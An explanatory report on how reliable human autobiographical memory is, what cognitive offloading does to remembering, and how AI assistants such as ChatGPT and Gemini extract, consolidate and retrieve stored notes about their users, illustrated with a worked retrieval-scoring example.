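# Leaving autobiographical memory to AI assistants: how reliable the record is and what its errors do

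## Remembering one's own life, and the assistants that now keep notes on it

Autobiographical memory is a person's memory of the events and facts of their own life, such as a wedding afternoon, the name of a first employer, or the years they lived in a particular flat. People have long supported it with aids, mainly diaries and photograph albums. More recently, AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini have begun storing notes about their users, writing most of them without being asked, and using them in later conversations. In this report, "the record" means everything an assistant holds about a user's life, including saved notes, summaries, past chats and recordings. An "entry" is a single stored statement in the record, such as "the user moved to Leeds in 2024".

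A record with many mistakes can still be more accurate than the memory it supplements, so it matters how well people remember their lives without help. People tend to overestimate how accurately they remember, but on at least one measure they are much more accurate than memory researchers expect.

### How people rebuild the past

Much of the current understanding of autobiographical memory comes from the psychologist Martin Conway and his colleagues. Conway and Loveday (2015), in *Remembering, imagining, false memories & personal meanings*, describe a store of knowledge arranged in layers. At the top is a life story, with broad themes such as work. Below it are lifetime periods ("working at university X"), then general events within a period, such as departmental talks, and finally episodic memories, which are fragments of actual experience, often visual images. A person remembering a particular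 day constructs the memory from this store rather than retrieving it whole. A cue activates some of the knowledge, the person uses what comes up to refine the cue, and the cycle repeats until a stable but temporary pattern forms across the layers. That pattern is the memory. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce (2000), in *The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System*, had already called memories "transitory mental constructions".

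Each act of remembering therefore starts afresh, from the cue and concerns the person has that day. It may also change the stored memory. A retrieved memory becomes temporarily unstable and has to stabilize again, which neuroscientists call reconsolidation. *Empathy-Mediated Narrative Reconstruction of Autobiographical Memory* (2026), a review of this literature, treats memory as something people keep updating by retelling it, but notes that reconsolidation depends on factors such as the memory's strength and age.

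Conway, Singer and Tagini (2004), in *The Self and Autobiographical Memory*, propose that memory has to do two jobs at once. The first is to keep an accurate log of what a person is doing, so that someone who has just locked the front door doesn't keep going back to lock it. This log only has to last a day or so, and most of it disappears quickly, much of it perhaps overnight. The second job is to support a stable account of who the person is. The few episodes that survive become attached to that account, where strict accuracy matters less. On this model, the "working self", meaning the goals and self-images active at the time, makes memories that confirm the present self-image easy to reach and may distort or block memories that undermine it. For example, a man who now believes he always hated school would recall miserable mornings there more easily than a good teacher, whom he might not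 recall at all.

The self depends on memory in turn. APS Observer's *Past Imperfect* (2022), a survey of recent research in a psychologists' magazine, describes a study in which McKenna Garland and colleagues followed seven patients whose brain damage affected their ability to store new information. The patients and their caregivers rated the patients' personalities five times over a year. The patients agreed with their caregivers about what they had been like before the injury but disagreed about what they were like now. Seven people is a very small sample, but the pattern fits Conway's account, in which old memories can keep a self-image stable but it goes out of date without new ones.

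Conway and Loveday describe a middle-aged man who vividly remembered his father calming him, when he was about four, by asking who was the first man on the moon. In the memory, his brother had just been born, and his father was talking to his mother by phone. Decades later the man realised that his brother was born in 1968, a year before the first moon landing. The brother and the caring father were real, and there was very probably a phone call. Conway and Loveday class the memory as "true to the self" but only weakly true to the event. They suspect that most people's memories lean the same way, and they hold that all memories are to some degree false. This claim about how memory works does not give an error rate, which would require studying people whose recollections can be checked.

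### How often unaided memory goes wrong

The best-known check of such memories began the day after the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, when Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had undergraduates at Emory University write down how they heard the news. *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010) describes what happened when 44 of them answered the same questions two and a half years later. The researchers scored each later account against the first one out of 7, with up to two points each for place, activity and informant and one for minor details such as the time of day. The mean was 2.95. Three students scored 7, and fifteen scored 0 or 1. Average confidence was 4.17 out of 5 and had no significant relation to accuracy. The day after the disaster, 21% said they had learned of it from television, but at the later test 45% had a memory centred on a television. Neisser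 and Harsch thought many students had recalled a real but later moment, one with more striking pictures, instead of the moment they first heard the news.

In 1989 the researchers interviewed 40 of the students and eventually showed them the accounts they had handwritten at the time. The written record did not restore the original memory for anyone who had misremembered. One student said of the event on the page that "it doesn't seem any more real". Most of those whose stories had changed seemed to prefer the new version. Some disputed their written accounts, and one suggested that he must have filled in the first questionnaire in a hurry.

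The Challenger group was small and its scores unusually poor. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-year follow-up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, followed 202 people who, within ten days of the 2001 terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, first described how they had heard about them. The surveys asked about six details, among them where the person was and whom they first spoke to. About eleven months later an average of 2.2 of the six no longer matched. Consistency slipped a little more by the third year and then held, with no significant change by the tenth. Hirst and colleagues also found that people who had changed a personal detail were more likely to repeat the new version than to correct it. With public facts, such as the number of planes, errors were more likely to give way to the right answer, and the researchers credit media coverage with some of that. Nobody's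 kitchen on the morning of September 11 gets media coverage. An assistant's record could in principle do for private life what the news did for the public facts, provided that its entries are right. (These figures measure agreement with a first report, which may have had errors of its own.)

Shocking news is not typical of what people have to remember about their lives. In *The Fallacy of an Airtight Alibi*, Laliberte, Yim and colleagues (2021) studied memory for ordinary days. A phone app logged the location, movement and surrounding sound of 51 adults every ten minutes for a month. A week later, the researchers named a time and asked each person to pick where they had been from four options. The answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 75% for guessing. People often had the right kind of day but the wrong week, and they made the most errors when the places they had to choose from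 were similar.

Memory errors also tend to favor the person remembering. Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996), in *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, checked 3,220 grades recalled by 99 college students. The students correctly recalled 89% of their A grades but only 29% of their D grades, and most errors were upward. In *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008) distinguished forgetting from distortion. They proposed that people first lose the specific memory, then fill the gap from general knowledge of what things were usually like, and that when the subject is emotional, most people fill it with something more pleasant than the truth. Conway's model, in which the working self protects a person's self-image, would predict something similar.

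People recall the larger facts of their lives more reliably, though not perfectly. *Long-Term Recall Error in Retrospective Family Surveys* (Fallesen, Loft and colleagues, 2026) compared what Danes aged 18 to 49 reported about living with a partner against the national population register. Even for the present, where faulty memory can't be the cause, the survey and register disagreed in 8% of cases. Disagreement rose by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points for each further year back, or roughly ten to twelve points over twenty years. The researchers think the pattern fits misreporting better than misremembering. People tire of long questionnaires, and some would rather leave a relationship out.

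In contrast, *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) found that what people recalled about events the researchers could verify was mostly accurate. According to APS Observer, 34 participants had been through a standard mask fitting at a Toronto-area hospital during the 2003 SARS outbreak, and 40 had taken a staged tour of a small art exhibition there. Days to years later, they described whatever they could remember, with only general encouragement. They had forgotten a great deal. The mask group, mostly interviewed years afterwards, recalled an average of 23 details each, while younger people on the tour recalled 79. But 93% to 95% of the details people recalled were correct, and no participant's accuracy fell below 70%.

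Differences in the tasks and events help explain why the two sets of results differ. Diamond's participants could stop talking when they ran out of things they were sure of, while Laliberte's had to choose a place and the Emory students had to say who told them and where. Most people also have few experiences that resemble a mask fitting, but many similar days at the office. People are mostly right about their past when they can leave things out, though they then omit a lot. If they have to say exactly where or when something happened, or who was involved, they are wrong perhaps a third of the time, and sometimes far more often. People are likely to ask an assistant for these specific details.

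### From the diary to the assistant

A diarist chooses what to record and writes every line. Lifelogging projects tried to remove that labour by capturing everything. Microsoft Research started the most famous one, MyLifeBits, in 2001. It was inspired by the Memex, a machine that the engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed long before to store and search a person's documents. The project's subject, the computer scientist Gordon Bell, digitised what he had read and written, his CDs and his email. The system collected the web pages he visited and his phone and message conversations more or less automatically, and a wearable camera took pictures as he went about. By 2016 he had stopped using the camera, and he thought the smartphone had largely fulfilled Bush's vision.

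MyLifeBits stored material for its owner to search and interpret, whereas an assistant writes its own account. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes how this developed in stages. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user's instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats, through a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The 2026 version builds the whole system on that process and updates memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel has replaced the list of separate facts.

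OpenAI describes applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" over several years, but gives no more precise figure. The new system went first to paying subscribers in the United States, with free accounts to follow within weeks. In November, Google released a page that sorts what Gemini holds about a user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Users can edit or delete the details and see a history of changes. The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge got it working on a free account abroad. Wearable recorders capture their owners' conversations, and personal agents work through a user's mail and calendar, so both can take in parts of a life that nobody would think to type into a chat.

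### Four ways for a record to be reliable

"Reliable" can mean several things here, and a record may be good in one sense and poor in another.

A record is faithful if its entries agree with what the user said or did, but what people say can differ from what they did. A student who misremembers a D as a B and mentions it to an assistant may get an entry that matches the conversation but gives the wrong grade. The record then preserves the flattering error, possibly for longer than the student would have remembered it. People also leave things out on purpose, as the Danish survey suggests. Checking entries against the chats they came from will catch the assistant's mistakes but not the user's.

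A record is complete enough if it holds what its owner will need for a given purpose. A dozen entries may be enough for restaurant suggestions, but someone trying to work out why a marriage ended needs many more, including things that seemed trivial at the time. The memories of Diamond's participants were accurate but far from complete. Remembering more is not always better. Conway, Singer and Tagini open their paper with Borges's character Funes, who forgets nothing and is overwhelmed by his own memories.

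An assistant's record is up to date if it reflects the person's life as it is now. An outdated entry was once true, so it is hard to spot from the wording alone. The Decoder reports that on OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's score for freshness rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% with the new system, and its score for retrieving facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%. Both scores are based on the assistant's answers to test questions, so an error in an entry that no question covers would not lower either score.

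Finally, a record lasts if its entries still exist, and can still be understood as they were first meant, when the owner wants them years later. Updating the record can conflict with this. The latest entry about Singapore is the best one for booking a dinner, but the entry it replaced may be more useful for remembering a life, because it preserves what the person expected before the trip. Neisser and Harsch could measure how much their students' memories had changed only because the sheets from January 1986 had stayed in a file, unaltered, for two and a half years.

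## What people stop remembering when something else keeps it

The Emory students filled in their 1986 questionnaires for a researcher, not as notes to themselves. Writing something down to look up later is a form of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Whatever holds the information, such as a shopping list or an assistant's notes, is an external store. Offloading generally works, and people with a list in front of them get nearly everything on it right. But they commit less of it to memory, so they would remember less without the list. Almost all the evidence for this comes from words and facts that people learned in a laboratory, which are a poor substitute for autobiographical memories.

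### How people decide what to hand over

People mostly offload what they expect to forget. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, showed 27 people 120 pairs of words for three seconds each. Half the pairs were easy because the words were closely related, and half were hard because the words were unrelated. After each pair, participants chose whether to save it to the computer, and they could save at most half of each list. They saved 75% of the hard pairs and 15% of the easy ones. Two repeats of the experiment gave similar figures.

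The test showed one word of each pair and asked for the other. A right answer earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half the trials, participants could also give up three points for a hint, the first two letters of the missing word, which appeared only if they had saved that pair. Because a right answer scored 40 points more than a wrong one, asking raised the expected score if the hint increased the chance of success by more than 7.5 percentage points. In the model that best fitted the choices, people expected less from a hint the better they knew the word, and they asked for one when their own chance of recall fell below about 61% for easy pairs and 43% for hard ones. A higher threshold for easy pairs was sensible because two letters help more with a word that the cue already suggests. When Hu and colleagues asked for confidence ratings in later experiments, low confidence predicted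 asking for help.

So people turn to an external record when they doubt their own memory. Someone as overconfident as the Challenger students would see no reason to check it, however good it was.

Trust in the store also matters, because people who think it may fail tend to remember the information themselves as well. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, tested this with plans, which people often go over in their minds until they have carried them out. They asked 320 students to learn word pairs such as DUNE and MANOR, watch for the first word during a later task, and type the second when it appeared. They guaranteed some students that the pairs would appear on the screen as a reminder. While the students waited, the researchers occasionally interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. Students with a guaranteed reminder were thinking about the plan 13% to 16% of the time, compared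 with 36% to 45% for those who expected no reminder. Students carried out 76% of the plans when the guaranteed reminder appeared but only 15% when it didn't, about half the 29% carried out by students who had not been promised a reminder.

### What people lose when the notes go missing

*Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?* (Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way Evan Risko's laboratory at the University of Waterloo measures this loss. Students see a list of words one at a time and write each one down. For the first three lists, they get their notes back at the test, which teaches them to rely on the notes. For the last two, they don't get their notes back, and the researchers warn them of this before they study one list but not the other. The students do the same writing and take the same unaided test for both lists, so the difference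 in their scores comes from what they expected.

People who expect to have their notes during a test remember less, and the difference is large in free recall, where they have to produce the words with no prompting. It is often 0.8 standard deviations or more (Cohen's *d*). Kelly and colleagues ran five experiments with a recognition test instead, in which people only have to say whether they have seen a word before, and found a difference of about 0.3. In one of the five, students recognized 82% of the words when they had expected to have their notes and 86% when they hadn't.

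People who expect to have their notes spend less time studying, which explains part of why they remember less, but not all of it. Kelly and Risko also found that people who expected to see only the beginnings of the words seemed to study as hard as people who expected no help, yet still remembered less. Intending to remember also makes a difference. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) summarizes three experiments by other researchers, with 172 participants each, in which the memory loss almost vanished when people knew that a memory test was coming, even though they had to offload the information. Writing things down seems to do little harm to someone who still means to remember them.

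Autobiographical memories are connected, so it also matters whether offloading weakens the links between them. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, gave students 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories. In two experiments with 40 students each, those who trusted their saved list recalled far fewer words than those who knew they would lose it (*d* = 2.28 and 2.44). They also missed more whole categories and were less likely to recall words from the same category together. On a recognition test, they identified 68% of the words they had seen, compared with about 85% for the other group, and accepted about 20% of words that had never appeared, roughly twice the other group's rate.

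The drop in recognition here is several times larger than in the Waterloo experiments. This may be because most students in Kelly's first experiment said they had planned to rely on their own memory anyway, since recognizing words is easy, while Magen and Tomer-Offen's students had got used to copying from their lists. Earlier Waterloo studies had suggested that people remember the general theme of an offloaded list even as they forget the items. Those lists had 10 to 15 words on a single theme, and Magen and Tomer-Offen think that only such a strong theme survives. They suggest that someone who loses a calendar might forget which days had meetings as well as what the meetings were.

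Offloading can also lead people to remember things that were never there. In *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020) used lists of words that all suggest a missing word, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake" for "sleep". Across three experiments, students who expected to have their notes but didn't get them recalled 42% to 48% of the listed words, compared with 71% to 78% when they knew they would have no notes. But 35% to 40% of them also recalled the missing word, compared with 10% to 21% when they knew they would have no notes. Lu and colleagues think that writing a list down is enough to leave its general meaning in memory, while the exact words fade unless people work at keeping them. Without the exact words, it is hard to reject a word that merely fits. Bahrick explained the errors in remembered college grades in much the same way.

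When the same students had their notes, they recalled over 95% of the words and almost never produced the missing one. The lab results therefore point to a risk when people lose access to a good record or never open it. They don't show that people with access are worse off.

### The Google effect and the camera

The best-known study is Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). As Nature describes it, the first experiment suggested that difficult questions made people think of computers and the internet. In other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer and remembered them less well if they believed the computer would save them. They often remembered which folder a statement was in better than the statement itself. In 2018 a large replication project repeated the first experiment without finding the effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that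 parts of the study have repeatedly failed to replicate, and cites it as a precursor to later work, not as evidence.

This is fair to the first experiment, but whether hard questions bring computers to mind has little to do with how saving affects memory. That effect again seems to depend on trust. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information only if they saw the saving process as reliable. The Waterloo experiments, which build up trust before testing anything, find large effects. People probably remember less of what they trust a machine to give back. None of these experiments tested the much bigger claim that the internet has made people's memories worse in general.

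In *Point-and-Shoot Memories* (2014), the psychologist Linda Henkel took students around an art museum and had them photograph some objects and only look at others. Afterwards they remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed, and fewer details about them. The loss disappeared when they had zoomed in on part of an object. The usual explanation, given by Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues in *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026), is that the students relied on the camera instead of their own memory.

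Later work makes this explanation doubtful. In *Forget in a Flash*, Soares and Storm (2018) had people delete each photo after taking it, or use an app that made photos disappear. The memory loss was just as large, even though nobody expected to see the photos again. Perhaps handling a camera takes attention away from the object. But in a study by Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017), people allowed to choose what to photograph remembered more of what they saw than people without a camera, though less of what they heard. If distraction is the main cause, a recorder that runs by itself all day should impair memory less than a phone held up at a concert.

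### What people gain

Saving one thing can make it easier to learn the next. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Stone had people study a file of words, save it or close it without saving, and then study a second file. People who had saved the first file remembered more of the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too short to interfere with remembering the second.

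Silva and colleagues looked for a similar benefit outside the laboratory. They asked 152 students to send an email exactly 48 hours later, at 7 p.m. Some set a reminder, some scheduled the email in advance, and the rest had to remember. In the first session, everyone also watched a news report about misinformation. Both aids made students more likely to get the email sent, but neither improved their recall of the report two days later. One email is not much to remember, so the aids may have freed little memory for the report. On this evidence, people who hand their appointments to an assistant should miss fewer of them, but they may not remember the rest of the week any better.

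The best evidence for a benefit to autobiographical memory comes from SenseCam, a small camera worn around the neck that takes pictures automatically. For *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen and colleagues (2007) gave the camera to healthy volunteers and found that looking at the images helped them recall their days. They distinguished remembering an event, or being able to relive some of it, from knowing that it must have happened. Someone who sees a photo of a sandwich on their desk can work out that they had lunch at work without remembering the lunch. The images supported both remembering and knowing, but the two effects changed differently over time.

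In the same year, Berry and colleagues described Mrs B, a patient with severe memory damage from brain inflammation. After reviewing SenseCam images of an event several times, she could recall about 80% of what had happened. Her recall had held up eleven months later, even though she had not looked at the pictures for the last three of those months. When she reviewed a written diary instead, she recalled about 49%, and after a month without reading it she recalled nothing. This was only one patient, but the pictures seem to have helped her build memories that lasted without them.

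In both camera studies, people went back over the pictures. The students in the word-list experiments remembered less because they stopped going over the words. A record of someone's life could either help or weaken their memory, depending on whether they reread it or leave it alone until they can't remember something.

### Remembering with a partner

People relied on each other to remember things long before search engines existed. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for the way partners divide up what they remember, with each knowing what the other holds. Wilson, Goodge and colleagues (2026), in *What Role(s) Will GenAI Play in Human Memory?*, describe three processes it depends on. Partners keep track of who knows what (which Wegner called directory updating), settle who is responsible for storing new information (information allocation), and plan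 whom to ask when they need something (retrieval coordination). For example, if one partner keeps the family birthdays and the other knows the history of the car, they don't need to discuss who will remember the date when a cousin has a baby.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the memory of 118 people who had been dating someone for at least three months. Some worked with their own partner and others with somebody else's. The researchers told some pairs which topics each person should remember, such as food for one and history for the other. The pairs studied together without talking, and each person then took the memory test alone. Real couples remembered more than strangers did when given no instructions, but less than strangers when assigned topics. The likely reason is that the assigned division interfered with one the couples already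 had.

People who recall something together usually produce less than they would if they worked separately and pooled their answers. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* found that this loss affects strangers and acquaintances but disappears among couples and friends, perhaps because they know which parts to leave to each other. According to *Collaborative Wayfinding*, people can divide up remembering as long as their shared knowledge of who knows what stays accurate enough.

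### How well an assistant fits the part

An AI assistant is a better candidate for a transactive memory partner than a search engine is. Wilson and colleagues cite an argument by Heersmink and Sutton that the internet isn't a transactive partner, because information flows only one way and there is no negotiation over who stores what. But a user can tell an assistant what to remember, and the assistant can bring up something relevant without being asked. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* relays three further objections, from Finley and colleagues, to counting technology as a partner. A person's external stores are scattered over albums, calendars and notebooks. They hold no information about what the person already knows. And they reproduce information faithfully, while people reconstruct it. Assistants with memory weaken all three objections. They weaken the third because they reword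 what they store, which makes them more like a human partner but loses the exact copying that makes a notebook dependable.

The main thing missing is a user who knows what the assistant holds. Partners in a couple learn what each other remembers by talking, or by noticing who usually deals with what. Assistants save most entries without being asked (96% of the 2,050 ChatGPT entries examined in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 2026), so the user often has no part in deciding what is stored. Many users don't know this happens. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found that a substantial group of participants thought an assistant's memory lasted for a single conversation, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) attributes a similar belief to most users. In *AI Never Forgets* (2026), Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users,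 most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. Yet the interviewees generally thought its memory was accurate and detailed, and that it never forgot.

Trusting a store heavily is risky when people know little about its contents. Hu's participants had chosen which pairs to save, and they asked for hints more often on those pairs, where asking could help. Someone who assumes that an assistant has kept what the doctor said may make no effort to remember it, and then find no entry. Someone may also forget something the assistant did keep and never ask for it, because they don't realize it is there. The memory pages that ChatGPT and Gemini now offer could serve as a directory, but only for people who read them.

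There is still little research on people who actually work with AI partners. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI for work. Participants described a one-sided partnership in which they gave the orders and the AI rarely took the initiative. They also complained that it forgot them with every new chat, which newer memory features are meant to fix. They checked facts that were new to them but generally trusted reworked versions of text they had supplied. A summary of someone's own life would resemble the reworked text, so people may be less inclined to check it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a questionnaire that measures transactive memory with generative AI, including how well people think the AI can remember. Testing whether those beliefs are right would require comparing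 them with the record itself.

People also lose track of whether they remembered something or looked it up. Across eight experiments in *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), Adrian Ward found that people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory. They also overestimated how well they would do on a later test without the internet. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a similar finding by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, and suggests that generative AI may strengthen the effect because its fluent answers resemble the user's own reasoning.

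In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas for solving problems and write a sentence about each one, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tested source monitoring by asking participants where each idea and sentence had come from. Participants did worst when the work was mixed. If the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of attributing the idea correctly were 95% lower than for unaided work. If the person had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, the odds were 86% lower. Because these figures are odds, the percentage of correct answers fell by less. People overestimated their accuracy on ideas by 12%. An assistant's entries are also mixed work, since the model puts the user's events into words.

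Other studies found that people remember little of what an AI produces for them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an essay-writing study of 54 people in which 83% of those using a language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that 85% of students who coded without AI could recall a line they had just submitted, while students with ChatGPT retained less. Both groups forgot at the same rate over the next 48 hours, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less initially. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* reports a trial in which students who studied with traditional methods outscored those who used ChatGPT by an 11 percent margin, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. But the traditional group spent an average of 5.8 hours on the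 assignment, compared with 3.2 for the ChatGPT group, so time alone might explain much of the gap.

### How far this applies to a life

We can infer very little about autobiographical memory from the size of the effects on word lists. Those tests came seconds or minutes after study, and the students were trying to learn the words, whereas people don't try to memorize a family dinner. If offloading impairs memory largely because people stop making an effort to remember, it should have little effect on memory for events they never tried to memorize. It should also have little effect on memory for anything they don't know the assistant has stored, because they would have no reason to make less effort.

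Forgetting should be greatest for details people deliberately leave to a record, such as a date, a name or the instructions for a new medicine. The laboratory tasks resemble these cases fairly closely. People often get such details wrong without help, so relying on an accurate record for them is usually worthwhile. The risks are losing the record or wrongly believing that it contains the answer.

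Relying on a record may weaken memory for events more gradually. People maintain memories by thinking about them and telling other people, and Dupre and Ball's students thought less about their plans when they trusted a reminder. That finding may not apply to events, because people have reasons to talk about their past other than fear of forgetting it. If a trusted record did lead someone to go over an event less often, they would probably remember less of it. They might also distort it less, since each retelling is a chance to change the story. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

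Wilson and colleagues note that little empirical work exists on AI use and memory. To test the effect directly, researchers could give people an assistant with its memory switched on or off for several months, then question them without the assistant about days that a phone had logged, as Laliberte and colleagues did over a single month.

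## How an assistant writes and retrieves its record of a user

An assistant's language model is the same for every user. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and conversations don't change them. When ChatGPT brings up a user's sister by name, software has just found the name in the record and placed it in the model's input along with the new message. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of such systems, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) express this as *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where π is the model's way of responding, *o* is what it can currently see, *m* is the retrieved memory, *Q* is the task and *a* is the response. Researchers also work on storing memories in the weights, but the assistants described here keep them outside the model. Companies may also train later models on people's chats, but this is separate from recalling one user's life.

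Six steps connect a conversation to a later answer: capture, extraction, storage, consolidation, retrieval and insertion. An invented message shows what can happen at each step. On Thursday 14 May 2026, a user called Helen writes, "Dad's been in hospital since Tuesday so I've pulled out of the half-marathon. Can you write a short email asking for my entry fee back?"

### From a message to an entry

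Capture is how an assistant receives material. Helen typed hers, but an assistant may also take in uploaded files, email or speech from a microphone. If she had phoned the race organisers instead, a chat-based record would contain nothing about the race.

In extraction, a model picks out what might be useful later and writes it as an entry. Helen only wanted a refund, and nobody will need that email again, but the model might keep some details from it and write "The user withdrew from a half-marathon because their father has been in hospital since 12 May 2026". This is close to what she said, except that the model replaced "Tuesday" with a date because by June nobody could tell which Tuesday she meant. It might also write "The user enjoys running", which is a guess, since she may have entered for charity and hated the training.

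Developers differ on whether to store such guesses. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code of twelve open-source agents and components for building them. The instructions for one assistant, GAIA, accept only the user's own statements as evidence and exclude anything the assistant said, so that its guesses don't turn into facts about the person. Miru, a companion app, stores impressions that the model forms of the user, which the user never confirms. Someone chatting with either one couldn't tell from a familiar-sounding reply which kind of entry it was based on. (Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they describe what the developers set up, not how the agents behave.)

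Some systems simply add a line to a list, while others keep short files on separate topics or one long summary. An entry usually needs a date. Many systems also store an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the entry's meaning, so that software can search by meaning as well as by exact words. The original chat often remains too, so Helen's own words may still exist even if the assistant normally works from the entry.

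### Rewriting the entry

A few weeks later, Helen mentions that her father is home. Consolidation should now update the entry, perhaps to "The user withdrew from a half-marathon in May 2026 while their father was in hospital". Even this careful version no longer states why she withdrew, since "while" has replaced "because". A shorter version might keep the hospital stay and drop the race.

This often happens when the user isn't there. Sentient, another assistant that Feng and colleagues examined, waits until the user is idle, then merges duplicate entries and resolves contradictions. The user may later notice that the replies have changed, without being told why.

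In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) built an influential early version for a simulated village whose characters ran on a ChatGPT model. Each character had a log of what it had seen and done. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the software gave the model the 100 latest entries and asked for three broad questions that those entries could answer. It then retrieved entries relevant to each question and had the model draw conclusions from them. For example, the model concluded that a student called Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, based on entries about him reading, writing and talking to a librarian.

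These conclusions went into the same log as the observations, and the model could base further conclusions on them. But each conclusion was stored with pointers to the entries it was based on. This record of sources, called provenance, lets someone check whether an afternoon in the library justified the word "dedicated".

### Choosing what the model sees

Park and colleagues also needed a way to choose among entries, because the full log was too long for the model to take in. Their retrieval rule gives every entry a score:

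score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of hours since the software last retrieved the entry, so it starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it writes the entry. Brushing one's teeth is an example of a 1, and a break-up is an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current question, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the entries becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them up using the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, which Park and colleagues all set to 1. It then gives the model the highest-scoring entries that fit in its context window.

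Suppose that in September Helen asks, "Did I run that half-marathon in the end?" Her record has three entries, including one from March that consolidation failed to update. Each cell in the table gives the raw value first, then the rescaled one.

| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from a half-marathon in May 2026 while father was in hospital (last retrieved 600 hours ago) | 0.05 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
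| Is training for a half-marathon (24 hours ago) | 0.89 → 0.89 | 3 → 0.17 | 0.78 → 0.97 | 2.03 |
| Wants a sofa for under £600 (2 hours ago) | 0.99 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 |

The outdated entry scores slightly higher because the software had retrieved it the day before, when Helen asked about running shoes. If only one entry fits, the model will read that she is training for a race she pulled out of four months earlier. In practice, both would nearly always fit, and a good model could work out the answer, especially if both entries had dates. The sofa entry scores 1.00 only because the sofa came up that afternoon.

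The rule suits a simulated village better than a record of a human life. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 every hour, so it halves in a little under six days and is close to zero for an entry that hasn't been retrieved for a year. The importance score is also fixed when the entry is written. A dull party where someone met their future husband might get a 2, and the rule has no way to raise that score later.

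Even so, most retrieval-based memory systems still use the rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Ombre Brain, one of the components that Feng and colleagues examined, has a similar scheme in which memories fade into an archive unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give a ranking formula in their descriptions of their assistants, but they do describe a mixture of two other methods. An assistant can start each chat with a standing summary of the user, which needs no ranking, or the model can run a search when a question seems to need one.

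Insertion, the last step, puts the selected text into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 memory system, a user asks what they need to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the reply names their camera, its waterproof housing and both kinds of flash they own, none of which they mentioned in the question. The model treats inserted text much like the rest of its input. Unless an entry such as "The user enjoys running" records where it came from, the model can't distinguish Helen's own statement from an earlier guess.

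### ChatGPT's notes and its background synthesis

ChatGPT's saved memories stay as written until something changes or removes them. A background process called dreaming draws on many conversations at once and keeps revising the result. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the improved version of memory as continually updating "a broader summary of relevant context". Users can switch back to the older list of saved memories where that option is available.

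A saved memory about Helen would be a sentence from 14 May that someone could trace to one message. Dreaming might combine that message with chats about shoes, hospital parking and her father's diet, and produce a sentence describing her as a runner who has been caring for a parent. That sentence may well describe her spring better, but it would have no single source and could change again next month.

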